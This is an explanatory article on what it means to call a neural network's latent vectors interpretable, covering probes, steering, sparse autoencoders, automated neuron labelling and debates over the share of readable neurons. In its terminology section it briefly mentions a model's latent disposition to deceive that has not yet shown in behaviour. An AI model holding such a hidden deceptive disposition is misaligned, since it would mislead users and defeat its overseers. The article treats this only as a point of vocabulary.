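# What it means to call a learned latent vector interpretable

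## What is a latent vector, and what can it mean to call one interpretable?

A latent vector is a list of numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. For example, a network that classifies photographs takes in pixel values, computes a series of these lists, each from the ones before, and outputs a label such as "cat". Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, and the numbers come to carry whatever information helps produce those outputs, without anyone choosing what they stand for.

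Researchers study latent vectors to find out how a network produces its outputs and what it has learned from its training data. They call a vector, or part of one, interpretable when they can make sense of it, but they use the word in different senses. It can mean that people can put the vector's meaning into words, that the network relies on the vector in a way people can follow, or that the vector matches something real outside the network. A vector can be interpretable in one sense but not the others, so treating evidence for one as evidence for another can lead to false conclusions about the network.

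### Where latent vectors arise

The simplest example of a latent vector is the output of a hidden layer in a neural network. The layer multiplies an input list x by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a fixed non-linear function f to each entry of the result, so that h = f(Wx + b). The list h is the latent vector, and researchers call each of its entries a neuron. The next layer does the same to h.

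An autoencoder is a network with two parts. The encoder turns an input into a code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from the code alone. If the code is much shorter than the input, it has to keep what matters most for rebuilding the input. Here the code is the latent vector, and the set of all possible codes is the latent space.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carry one vector per token from layer to layer. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vector after layer ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ − 1 plus two contributions (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals). One comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other from a small network that works on each token separately. This running total is called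 the residual stream. Most work on language models calls latent vectors "activations" or "activation vectors".

### Which part of the vector carries the meaning

Someone who calls a latent vector h = (h1, h2, …, hd) interpretable may mean the whole vector. Barez and colleagues, for example, cover methods that train a language model to describe an entire activation vector in words. More often the claim is about part of the vector, most obviously a single coordinate such as h2.

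A single coordinate often has no clear meaning. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection, a property that researchers call polysemanticity. Researchers can instead look for meaning in directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the coordinates, v1·h1 + v2·h2 + … + vd·hd, treated as one quantity. Suppose a network tracks the sentiment s and the topic t of a text, but its two neurons hold a = s + t and b = s − t. Neither neuron represents sentiment or topic alone, but (a + b)/2 = s, so the direction that gives each neuron a weight of one half represents sentiment exactly.

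Some quantities need more than one direction. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, which fits naturally on a circle in a plane but badly on a line. The unit is then a subspace, the set of all combinations of two or more directions. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues for stating interpretability claims in the language of causal inference. It points out that a probe that looks for one direction will find the most predictive one and miss the rest of the subspace, and that probes fitted on different data may find different directions.

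Researchers usually use the word "feature" for a neuron, direction or subspace that they single out for study. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as "simply a subspace" and treat whether it means anything as a separate, empirical question. This definition is the most convenient one when the feature's meaning is in doubt.

### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept (a property that people can name) from a latent vector. They collect inputs, mark which ones have the concept, run them through the network and record the vectors. Then they fit a simple formula, typically a weighted sum of the coordinates converted into a probability. If the probe does well on fresh inputs, the vector carries information about the concept, and the weights give a direction for it. A cruder way to find a direction is to subtract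 the average vector of the inputs without the concept from the average vector of those with it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), a study of what makes a direction effective for changing a model's behaviour, uses both methods.

Unlike probing, an intervention changes the network's computation. Researchers alter the latent vector, let the remaining layers compute from the altered version, and compare the new output with the original. In an ablation, they remove a feature, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. In steering, they add a direction v, scaled by a strength α, so that h becomes h + αv.

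A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train on the latent vectors of the first. It rewrites each vector as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary,

h ≈ b + z1·f1 + z2·f2 + … + zm·fm,

where m is much larger than the number of coordinates in h, b is a fixed offset, and almost all of the z's are zero for any one input. The hope is that each f will go with a single concept even where the neurons mix many. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a sense of the scale. In one SAE for Anthropic's model Claude, about 100 units out of 34 million are active at a time, and together they stand in for a residual stream of some 10,000 numbers. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, with the complication that Claude itself did the interpreting. No concept labels enter the training of an SAE, so somebody has to work out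 afterwards what its units mean, if they mean anything.

### Five senses of "interpretable"

A feature is *readable* when people can describe its activity with a label such as "mentions of London". They should be able to predict from the label when the feature will and won't be active. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses a related term, "monosemantic", for a feature that responds selectively to one coherent concept.

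A concept is *decodable* from a vector if a probe can predict the concept from the vector. No part of the vector has to make sense to a person, since the probe may combine weak evidence from hundreds of coordinates. The terminology is not standard. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) calls a quantity "readable" rather than decodable when a linear probe predicts it better than chance.

A third sense concerns what the network does with the vector. A feature is *used* if changing it changes the output, and it is used as its label suggests if the output changes in the matching way. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a study of models that reason in latent vectors, separates information observable in activations from information the model causally uses. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) requires both decodability and a causal effect on the output for a reliable analysis. Xun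 found a large gap between the two in six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training. Probes picked up the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest snapshot in the study. Yet in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions of the same length. The test used a single push at a single layer, so another intervention might have worked.

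The vector may also *match a world factor*, a property of the world that helped to produce the data, such as the colour of a photographed object or a reviewer's opinion. Research on "disentanglement" aims for this, with one coordinate for each factor. Meeting this standard depends only on how the vector relates to the world, so a layer could match the world's factors perfectly even if the rest of the network did not use it.

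Finally, a feature may be *usable by a particular person* for a particular purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as being able to give a human an explanation "in understandable terms". They also observe that a doctor at a bedside has seconds to take in an explanation while a scientist may have days, and that an expert has background knowledge that a layperson lacks.

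### A review classifier with three coordinates

A small invented network shows how the senses of "interpretable" differ. It reads customer reviews, half of them favourable, and outputs "positive" or "negative". Just before the output, it computes a latent vector with three coordinates.

The first, h1, is sentiment, which is +1 if the review is favourable and −1 if not. The second, h2, is topic, which is +1 for restaurants and −1 for airlines. Customers in this data mostly like restaurants and dislike airlines, so h2 agrees with h1 in 90% of reviews. The third, h3, is 1 on 2% of reviews and 0 on the rest. Nobody can find a pattern in the 2%, which are spread evenly across favourable and unfavourable reviews and across both topics. The output is the sign of h1 + 3·h3.

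On the 98% of reviews where h3 is 0, the output equals sentiment. Where h3 is 1, the sum is 4 or 2, so the output is positive regardless of the review's sentiment.

Topic (h2) is perfectly readable, and it is a real factor in the world, since reviews of airlines and restaurants contain different words. It also predicts the output about 89% of the time. Topic agrees with the output in 90% of the reviews where h3 is 0 and in half of those where h3 is 1, which gives 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.892. But h2 does not appear in the formula for the output, so flipping its sign on every review would leave every output unchanged. Topic predicts the output only because customers like one business more than the other. If they came to like both equally, topic would predict the output no better than chance, even though the network had not changed.

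Topic would still be decodable even if h2 were deleted. A probe that is given only h1 and predicts "restaurant" for every favourable review is right 90% of the time.

By contrast, the third coordinate, h3, has no name, and knowing its value reveals nothing about sentiment or topic, but it determines the output whenever it is active. Its apparent importance depends on how researchers measure it. Ablating h3 changes the output only where h3 is 1 and the review is unfavourable, which is 1% of all reviews, so a ranking of features by average effect would put it far below sentiment. Setting h3 to 1 on every review, however, would make every output positive.

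| | h1, sentiment | h2, topic | h3, no name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | yes | yes | no |
| Concepts decodable from it | sentiment; topic with 90% accuracy | topic; sentiment with 90% accuracy | none that people can name |
| Used by the network | yes, unless h3 is active | no | yes, and decisive when active |
| Matches a world factor | yes | yes | none known |

Usability has no row because it depends on the user. A manager who has learned that "the output is the sentiment" will predict 99% of the outputs correctly, which may be all they need. An auditor looking for faults needs to find the other 1%, which are all unfavourable reviews that the classifier labels positive, and the readable coordinates do not help to find them.

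Something close to this happens in a real network, described in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026). The network models data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. It condenses the light pulses of each event into 256 numbers, and a final component, the direction head, uses only those numbers to compute where the neutrino came from. The team trained SAEs on the 256-number vectors and found features for physical concepts, including an event's brightness and signal quality. They checked the features on held-out events and across independently trained dictionaries. Removing or overwriting the features, singly or in groups, hardly changed the predicted direction. A poor reconstruction cannot explain the lack of effect, because replacing the whole vector with the SAE's reconstruction shifted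 the prediction by only 0.65 degrees, while replacing it with its average shifted the prediction by 56 degrees on average. A single direction in the 256-dimensional space, with no simple physical name, dominated the head's overall sensitivity, although sensitivity varied a good deal from event to event.

The team then trained a second head on the same frozen 256-number vectors to estimate the size of the error in the predicted direction. This head did depend on the brightness and quality features, which the first head had ignored. A feature can therefore be called used or unused only relative to a particular later component.

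### Causes in the network and causes in the world

The phrase "causally meaningful", which researchers sometimes use to avoid the vagueness of "interpretable", is also ambiguous. It can mean that a vector corresponds to a cause in the world or that it has an effect inside the network. In the review classifier, topic is a cause in the world because it shapes the words customers write, but it has no effect inside the network. The third coordinate does have an effect inside the network, but it corresponds to no known cause in the world. Sentiment is a cause in both senses, which makes the difference between them easy to overlook.

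The split follows a division between research communities. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers who study the internals of trained networks usually make no assumption about what generated the data. Researchers in the neighbouring field of causal representation learning assume that true underlying factors produced the data, and study when a method can recover them.

The same issue came up earlier in a debate about model inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) examined Shapley values, a method for dividing the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. One version of the method removes the statistical dependence between inputs before assigning credit, and the other keeps it. The team trained a model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The first version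 gave body mass index no credit, but the second gave it some because it varies with inputs the model does use. Body mass index has the same role in this example as topic has in the review classifier.

Chen and colleagues concluded that both versions are legitimate and that the choice depends on the purpose. For people who wanted to lower the default risk that a loan model assigned to them, the first version identified changes that were far more effective. A second test used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The second version recovered more of the 40, because the model had tended to pick one gene from each correlated group and drop the others. Spreading credit over correlated genes gives a biologist a better list of candidates to test, but it does not show which of them are causes.

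### The words "latent" and "feature"

Like "interpretable", "latent" has more than one meaning. In ordinary speech it describes something present but not yet showing. Statisticians use it for an unobserved variable that they postulate to explain observed data. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) uses the statistical sense when it defines a concept as a latent variable, such as tense or topic, that helped produce a text. In this sense, a latent variable is outside the network and may be impossible to measure.

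The latent vector of a neural network is hidden only in the sense that it is neither input nor output. Anyone with access to the network can print every number in it. Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) uses "a latent" more narrowly, to mean one unit of the learned dictionary. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reserves "feature" for a true concept that the model operates on and "latent" for an SAE direction that may encode it. In AI safety, a "latent goal" is a disposition that stays dormant until circumstances bring it out. The sentence "the model has a latent for deception" could therefore refer to a dictionary unit or to a disposition to deceive that has not yet shown up in the model's behavior.

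Definitions of "feature" also differ on which of the review classifier's coordinates count as features. Under Joshi and colleagues' geometric definition, all three do. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, which rules out topic. It is less clear whether the third coordinate meets their definition, because they allow that a network may have concepts people have no words for, but in the same chapter they use "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts.

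### A complaint with a history

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he advised that "any assertion regarding interpretability should fix a specific definition". He sorted the term's several meanings into two families: transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which conveys something useful about a trained model, possibly without showing how it works. The form of transparency closest to the question about latent vectors is what Lipton calls decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. He warned against trusting such explanations too readily. For example, the weight that connects vaccination to flu risk in a linear model can change sign depending on whether the model also includes old age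 and weak immunity.

Doshi-Velez and Kim made a similar complaint a year later, writing that evaluation in the field rested largely on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of test: experiments with real users on real tasks, experiments with people on simplified tasks, and formal stand-ins, such as sparsity, that involve no people. The third kind needs the fewest resources, but its value depends on earlier evidence that the stand-in tracks what people understand.

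The confusion persisted in 2021, when the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* noted that papers with "explainability" in their titles were sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa. By then the term "mechanistic interpretability" was also spreading. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, had introduced it in 2020 to distinguish the study of a network's inner workings from methods that highlight the influential pixels of an image. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of the label. The strictest covers only research that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one covers any description of a network's internals. The other two are social. One refers to work by a particular community, largely people who came to the subject through concern about AI safety, and the other refers to all interpretability research. A probe that finds topic in the review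 classifier is mechanistic under the loose technical use but not under the strict one.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also recall a dispute over whether an explanation must be faithful, meaning accurate about what the network does, or only plausible to people. "The classifier goes by topic" is a plausible explanation that fits 89% of the outputs, but it is false. More recently, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a strict definition of mechanistic interpretability, under which an explanation must refer to real entities within the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain and yield testable predictions. Barez and colleagues, surveying the field a year later, still describe its scope and standards as evolving.

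## How does a latent vector get a human-readable label?

Researchers label a feature by looking at when it is active and finding words that fit. Every labeling method has a rule for deciding when a label is good enough, and the share of features that count as readable depends heavily on that rule. In 2023, an OpenAI project started by Nick Cammarata found about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model interpretable. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* put the share in a newer model at roughly 90%.

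### Reading the strongest examples

In the simplest method, researchers run the network over a large collection of texts or images, record how active the feature is on each input, and sort the inputs by activity. Then they look at the top ten or twenty and write down what these have in common. If the top twenty passages all mention London, the label is "mentions of London".

In a collection of a million tokens, the top twenty make up 0.002% of the evidence. The feature may be weakly active on thousands of other tokens for other reasons, and sorting by activity does not show passages about London where the feature is inactive. The label also depends on the collection. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) compared the top sentences for the same neurons in the language model BERT across several datasets. A neuron could seem to stand for one concept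 in one dataset and an unrelated concept in another.

People can also overlook what the examples share. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it became the best-known example of polysemanticity. Cammarata now argues that the neuron detected a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an MIT Technology Review report. People can find some common property in almost any two things, so the V-shape account is more than a guess only if it predicts new cases, such as a response to V shapes in pictures that contain neither a cat nor a car.

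### Word intrusion

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) studied topic models with an experiment instead of relying on one person's reading. A topic model describes each document by a latent vector of proportions, such as 60% of one topic and 40% of another. Each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, and researchers usually chose its name by reading its most probable words.

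To test whether those words belong together, the team took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word with a low probability in that topic and a high one in another. They shuffled the six words and asked people to pick the one that did not fit. The score is the share of people who find the intruder. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", the intruder is easy to spot. In a jumbled topic, people can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right. In a second task, people saw part of a document with four topics and picked the topic that did not belong to the document.

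The team ran both tasks on topics from *New York Times* and Wikipedia articles. Models that better predicted unseen text did not have more coherent topics, and sometimes had less coherent ones. Predictive fit was the usual measure of a topic model at the time, and this result was a reason not to use it to judge readability.

The word intrusion test checks whether people see a pattern, without asking them to name it. A topic can therefore get a perfect score and still receive a bad label. The test also covers only the topic's five most probable words, although the thousands of less probable words may together hold most of its probability.

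### Network Dissection

For image networks, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the choice of label in *Network Dissection*. They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had marked some 1,200 concepts, many of them pixel by pixel. The concepts included objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours.

A unit in an image network produces a small grid of activations, one for each region of the picture. The team set a separate threshold for each unit, at the level that the unit exceeds in only 0.5% of all positions across the dataset. They enlarged the grid to the size of the picture and kept the area above the threshold. Then they compared that area with the marked area for every concept:

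IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here M_k(x) is the area of image x where unit k is above its threshold, L_c(x) is the area that people marked as concept c, and the sums run over the images. The ratio, called "intersection over union", is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The unit's label is the concept with the highest ratio, if that ratio exceeds 0.04.

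A threshold of 0.04 is low. If the unit's area and the concept's area are the same size, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. Bau and colleagues noted that changing the threshold changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks much the same. The method is therefore better for comparing how many readable units different networks have than for establishing an absolute count.

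The procedure discards the weakest 99.5% of a unit's activations before making any comparison. It can only assign labels from its list of concepts, so a unit with a clear meaning that isn't on the list gets either no label or the wrong one. The method still gave evidence that single units are worth studying. When the team randomly rotated a layer's vectors, which mixes the units but loses no information, far fewer concepts had a matching unit.

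### Letting a language model write and test the label

Text has no pixels to compare, and a large language model has too many neurons for people to read examples for each. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) instead used GPT-4 to label the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 of them, and to test those labels. The procedure had three steps.

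1. GPT-4 reads a few excerpts on which the neuron is most active, with the activation on each token rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 then gets the label without the activations, and predicts the activation on each token of other excerpts.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the neuron's activity, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation. Predicting high activity on a token where the neuron is inactive lowers the score, so this test, unlike a list of top examples, accounts for a label's false positives.

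The choice of excerpts for the second step strongly affects the scores. When the team mixed top-activating excerpts with random ones, 5,203 neurons scored above 0.7, meaning the predictions accounted for roughly half of the variation in activity. These are the 1.7% that Cammarata now cites as the project's "most generous measure". With random excerpts alone, only 732 neurons, or 0.2%, scored that high. Random text contains few strong activations, so a high score on it depends on predicting the weak ones.

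A label can score low even when the neuron responds to a clear pattern. The labeller may have missed the pattern, the pattern may be hard to express in a sentence, or the predicting model may have misapplied a good label. High scores can also mislead. A later audit found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident labels, and features of networks with random weights can score well.

### Detection

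Predicting a number for every token is slow and expensive. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed cheaper tests. In detection scoring, a judge model receives the label and a set of passages, and marks the ones where it expects the feature to be active. In a variant called fuzzing, some words in a passage are highlighted, and the judge decides whether those are the words on which the feature is active.

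Detection doesn't measure activation strength, but researchers can choose passages from any part of the feature's activation range. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest examples tended to be too narrow to cover the weaker ones. Showing the labeller examples from across the range produced labels that worked better overall.

A label can score well on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages and still be a poor guide to when the feature fires in ordinary text. Suppose a judge using the label is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, and the feature is active in 1% of ordinary passages. Among 10,000 ordinary passages, the judge will mark 95 of the 100 active ones, but will also wrongly mark 495 of the 9,900 inactive ones. Only 16% of the marked passages would then activate the feature.

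### One neuron, several verdicts

A hypothetical neuron shows how much latitude these choices allow. Over 10,000 tokens, its activation is 10 on each of 20 mentions of London, 4 on each of 60 mentions of other British places, 1 on each of 900 tokens with no apparent pattern, and 0 on the rest. The proposed label is "mentions of London".

| Activations that count | Active tokens | Share that the label fits |
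|---|---|---|
| above 5 | 20 | 100% |
| above 2 | 80 | 25% |
| above 0 | 980 | 2% |

Simulating the neuron from this label, by predicting 10 for London and 0 elsewhere, gives a correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. That score would have put the neuron among the 1.7% in 2023, even though the label fits only 2% of the tokens that activate the neuron. Correlation depends on squared deviations, so one activation of 10 counts about as much as a hundred activations of 1.

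The broader label "British places", which predicts 10 for all 80 mentions, does slightly better, at 0.79. A detection test that compared passages about London with random text would hardly distinguish the two labels, since random text rarely mentions any British place. Whether the neuron has one job or two related jobs depends on whether we describe it as "British places, especially London" or "London, and also other British places".

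The 900 weak activations are harder to deal with by rewording the label. They may be noise, but they make up two-thirds of the neuron's total activation. To find out whether they matter, researchers have to remove them and see how the network's output changes.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's estimate comes from what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. In these audits, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

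These neurons are the hidden units of MLPs, the small networks that process each token separately. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron adds either a fixed vector w or its opposite to the residual stream, and each sign is called a pole. A neuron that has a positive activation for London and a negative one for tax law counts as two clean poles, whereas a method that treats the neuron as a single unit would record two unrelated concepts.

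The 2023 figures came from other models and stricter criteria. Besides the OpenAI project, Cammarata cites *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Anthropic researchers studied a small one-layer language model. A human rater scored neurons and SAE features on a 14-point rubric that included the rater's confidence in a label and how well the examples fitted it. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The examples spanned the full range of activations, so a neuron that was easy to interpret only at its highest activations scored poorly.

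| | Network | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | correlation above 0.7 on top and random excerpts | 1.7% of neurons |
| *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023 | one-layer model | human rating across the activation range | median neuron 0 out of 14 |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | one main job, with related offshoots allowed | roughly 90% of poles |

The labelling tools also improved. In 2023, GPT-4 labelled a neuron after reading a few excerpts. By 2026, AI agents could form a hypothesis about a neuron, run experiments on it and revise the label. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions until his team found that it often detects when the word "boat" is about to come. The tool had missed this because it looked only at the text before each token.

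We can't tell from the rise from 1.7% to 90% how much neurons themselves have changed, because the model, the tools and the criterion all differed. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 is better controlled. In 2019, he and his colleagues found almost no interpretable neurons in the network's last layer. He has since retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Architecture can evidently make a large difference, at least in an image network, though better tools also contributed to the new result.

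Cammarata warns against treating the 90% as precise. The figure varies with the threshold for weak activations, the depth of the layer and "what you view as 'one thing'". A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and the *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. When he considers only strong activations, the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures rises to about 97%, in relatively small samples. He kept a number in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one.

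Cammarata thinks why several concepts share a neuron matters more than how many do. The leading explanation for polysemanticity had been superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together wherever they interfere least. If that were right, a researcher who knew one of a neuron's concepts could infer almost nothing about the others. Cammarata proposes that during training, neurons instead add new concepts that branch off from those they already detect, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron's training history explains how these are related, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call them an arbitrary mixture.

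A short label can be inaccurate even when we understand how the neuron came to respond to a mixture of inputs. Someone who uses the label "iy" to predict when the neuron will fire will still be wrong about "do it yourself". The example suggests that the mixture is not arbitrary, but it doesn't settle whether the neuron has one concept or three.

### The companion paper

A team at Goodfire, where Cammarata works, published technical results three weeks after the MIT Technology Review report, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

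When the team set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at each step, the model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that labels should mainly describe the strong activations, since the model depends on those most.

They also judged whether a neuron has a single function by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, instead of by whether the texts that activate it look alike. They then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" with a common function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic, and that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what a researcher treats as a single concept.

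Agents then wrote labels, which the team tested. Using the labels, a judge model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with the invented neuron, a label that is too broad can pass this test, because random text is an easy comparison. A stricter test used simulation, but measured damage to the model's predictions instead of correlation. The team removed a neuron, which made the predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had predicted from the label. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also use a label to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That is good evidence that the label captures what drives the neuron at its peak, but little evidence about weaker activations.

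Later measurements suggest that weak activations are harder to dismiss in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share ranged from 37.9% for the smallest model to 21.5% for the largest, compared with 7.8% in the Goodfire paper. Even in Goodfire's own model, the share was 12% when the count included an always-active expert that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. The post tests sparsity, not labels. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to check the 90% claim, but that study had not appeared by early December 2026.

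### Objections to the essay

The essay drew wide attention and some sharp criticism. According to *Media Monitor*, citing MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals are understood, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far. He also said that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

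The companion paper partly answers Potts by replacing impressions with measurements. It does not confirm the 90% figure, because it used a different model and different criteria.

Earlier research lends some support to Nanda's view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. Sparsity does not guarantee readability, though. Paulo and colleagues had found SAE features much easier to label than neurons, even when they kept only the most active neurons. They used 2024 tools, so their result does not rule out that agents would now do better on neurons.

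Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A neuron can have a clear label while nobody knows what the network computes by combining it with other neurons. Measurements by inneratom-ai show that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token to stay within the 2.9% limit, roughly twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a person could not follow how the model chose a single word by reading the labels one by one.

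Other responses concern what the labels describe. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This standard is more lenient than requiring one concept per neuron, because a neuron can contribute different concepts on different occasions and still pass. They also show that a label based on inputs can miss what a neuron adds. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" when a prompt asks about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and the neuron's automated label does not mention John.

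*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) returns to the choice of texts, which had already misled people about BERT's neurons. testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but notes that researchers began studying network internals partly to explain and predict harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A label that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations, where people would need it most.

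Readable neurons would not make every latent vector in a language model readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects the residual stream to store extra features in overlapping directions (superposition). The residual stream needs compression more because it carries information from many layers in a limited number of coordinates, while superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, researchers could label MLP neurons directly but would have to find the meaningful directions in the residual stream before labeling them.

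## Does a readable label show what the network has learned?

A label describes which inputs activate a feature. It can be accurate even if the network has learned nothing, because patterns in a feature's activity can come from the text itself or from the method that found the feature. Label scores, such as how well a judge model predicts a feature's activity from its label, do not distinguish these patterns from ones the network learned.

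Researchers can test whether readable features reflect what the network has learned by replacing the trained network, or part of the tool used to interpret it, with random numbers and checking whether readable features still appear. Most of these tests use sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies were the published snapshots from before the first training step. In others, the team replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A third group was randomized in the same way but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the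 model's input. All the copies predict text very badly.

A language model labeled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and scored each label by fuzzing, the variant of detection that uses highlighted words. For the largest Pythia model, labels for features from the random copies scored about as well as labels for features from the trained model.

The team also checked that the test could give a bad score. In the trained model, they replaced each token's embedding with new random noise at every occurrence, so "papers" entered the model as a different vector each time. The labels then scored barely above chance. High scores evidently required a consistent vector for each token but not trained weights.

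The result does not hold for every model. In the smallest Pythia models, the random copies scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and *Towards Monosemanticity* had found a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer model. An earlier study of chess-playing transformers found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because a rare word often corresponds to a distinct concept. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

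### Why the structure of text survives

A simplified model shows how random weights can leave the structure of text intact. Suppose each input vector is x = Dz + e. Here z is a long list, almost all zeros, that records which items are present, each column of D is the direction for one item, and e is a little noise. A layer that multiplies x by a random table of weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z + We.

The list z is the same as before, and only the directions have changed, from the columns of D to the columns of WD. An SAE trained on the new vectors can find the new directions, and each will be active on the same inputs as the one it replaced. If one entry of z records the word "papers", the random layer still has a direction for "papers".

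Real layers also apply non-linear functions, which this formula leaves out. In simulations, Heap and colleagues found that a small random network with a non-linear step preserved the sparse structure and could sharpen it. But when they fed it Gaussian noise, the output looked almost as sparse as it did for structured data. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the structure of text or add some of their own.

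The features from the random copies were mostly very simple. One was active on "papers", another on "small", and a third on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. The team measured this simplicity by calculating the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens. Entropy is zero if all the activity falls on one token, and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Average entropy stayed low in the random copies, but in the trained models it rose from layer to layer as features came to respond to a wider range of tokens.

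The trained model also had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. In the random copies, labels generally got worse as the range of tokens grew. So training made a difference that the average label score did not show. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

The label "the word 'papers'" may be accurate, but it is weak evidence of learning because an untrained network can also have a feature that fits it. A label such as "economic growth and development" is better evidence if the feature responds to many different words with related meanings, since random weights have no obvious way to group those words.

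### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

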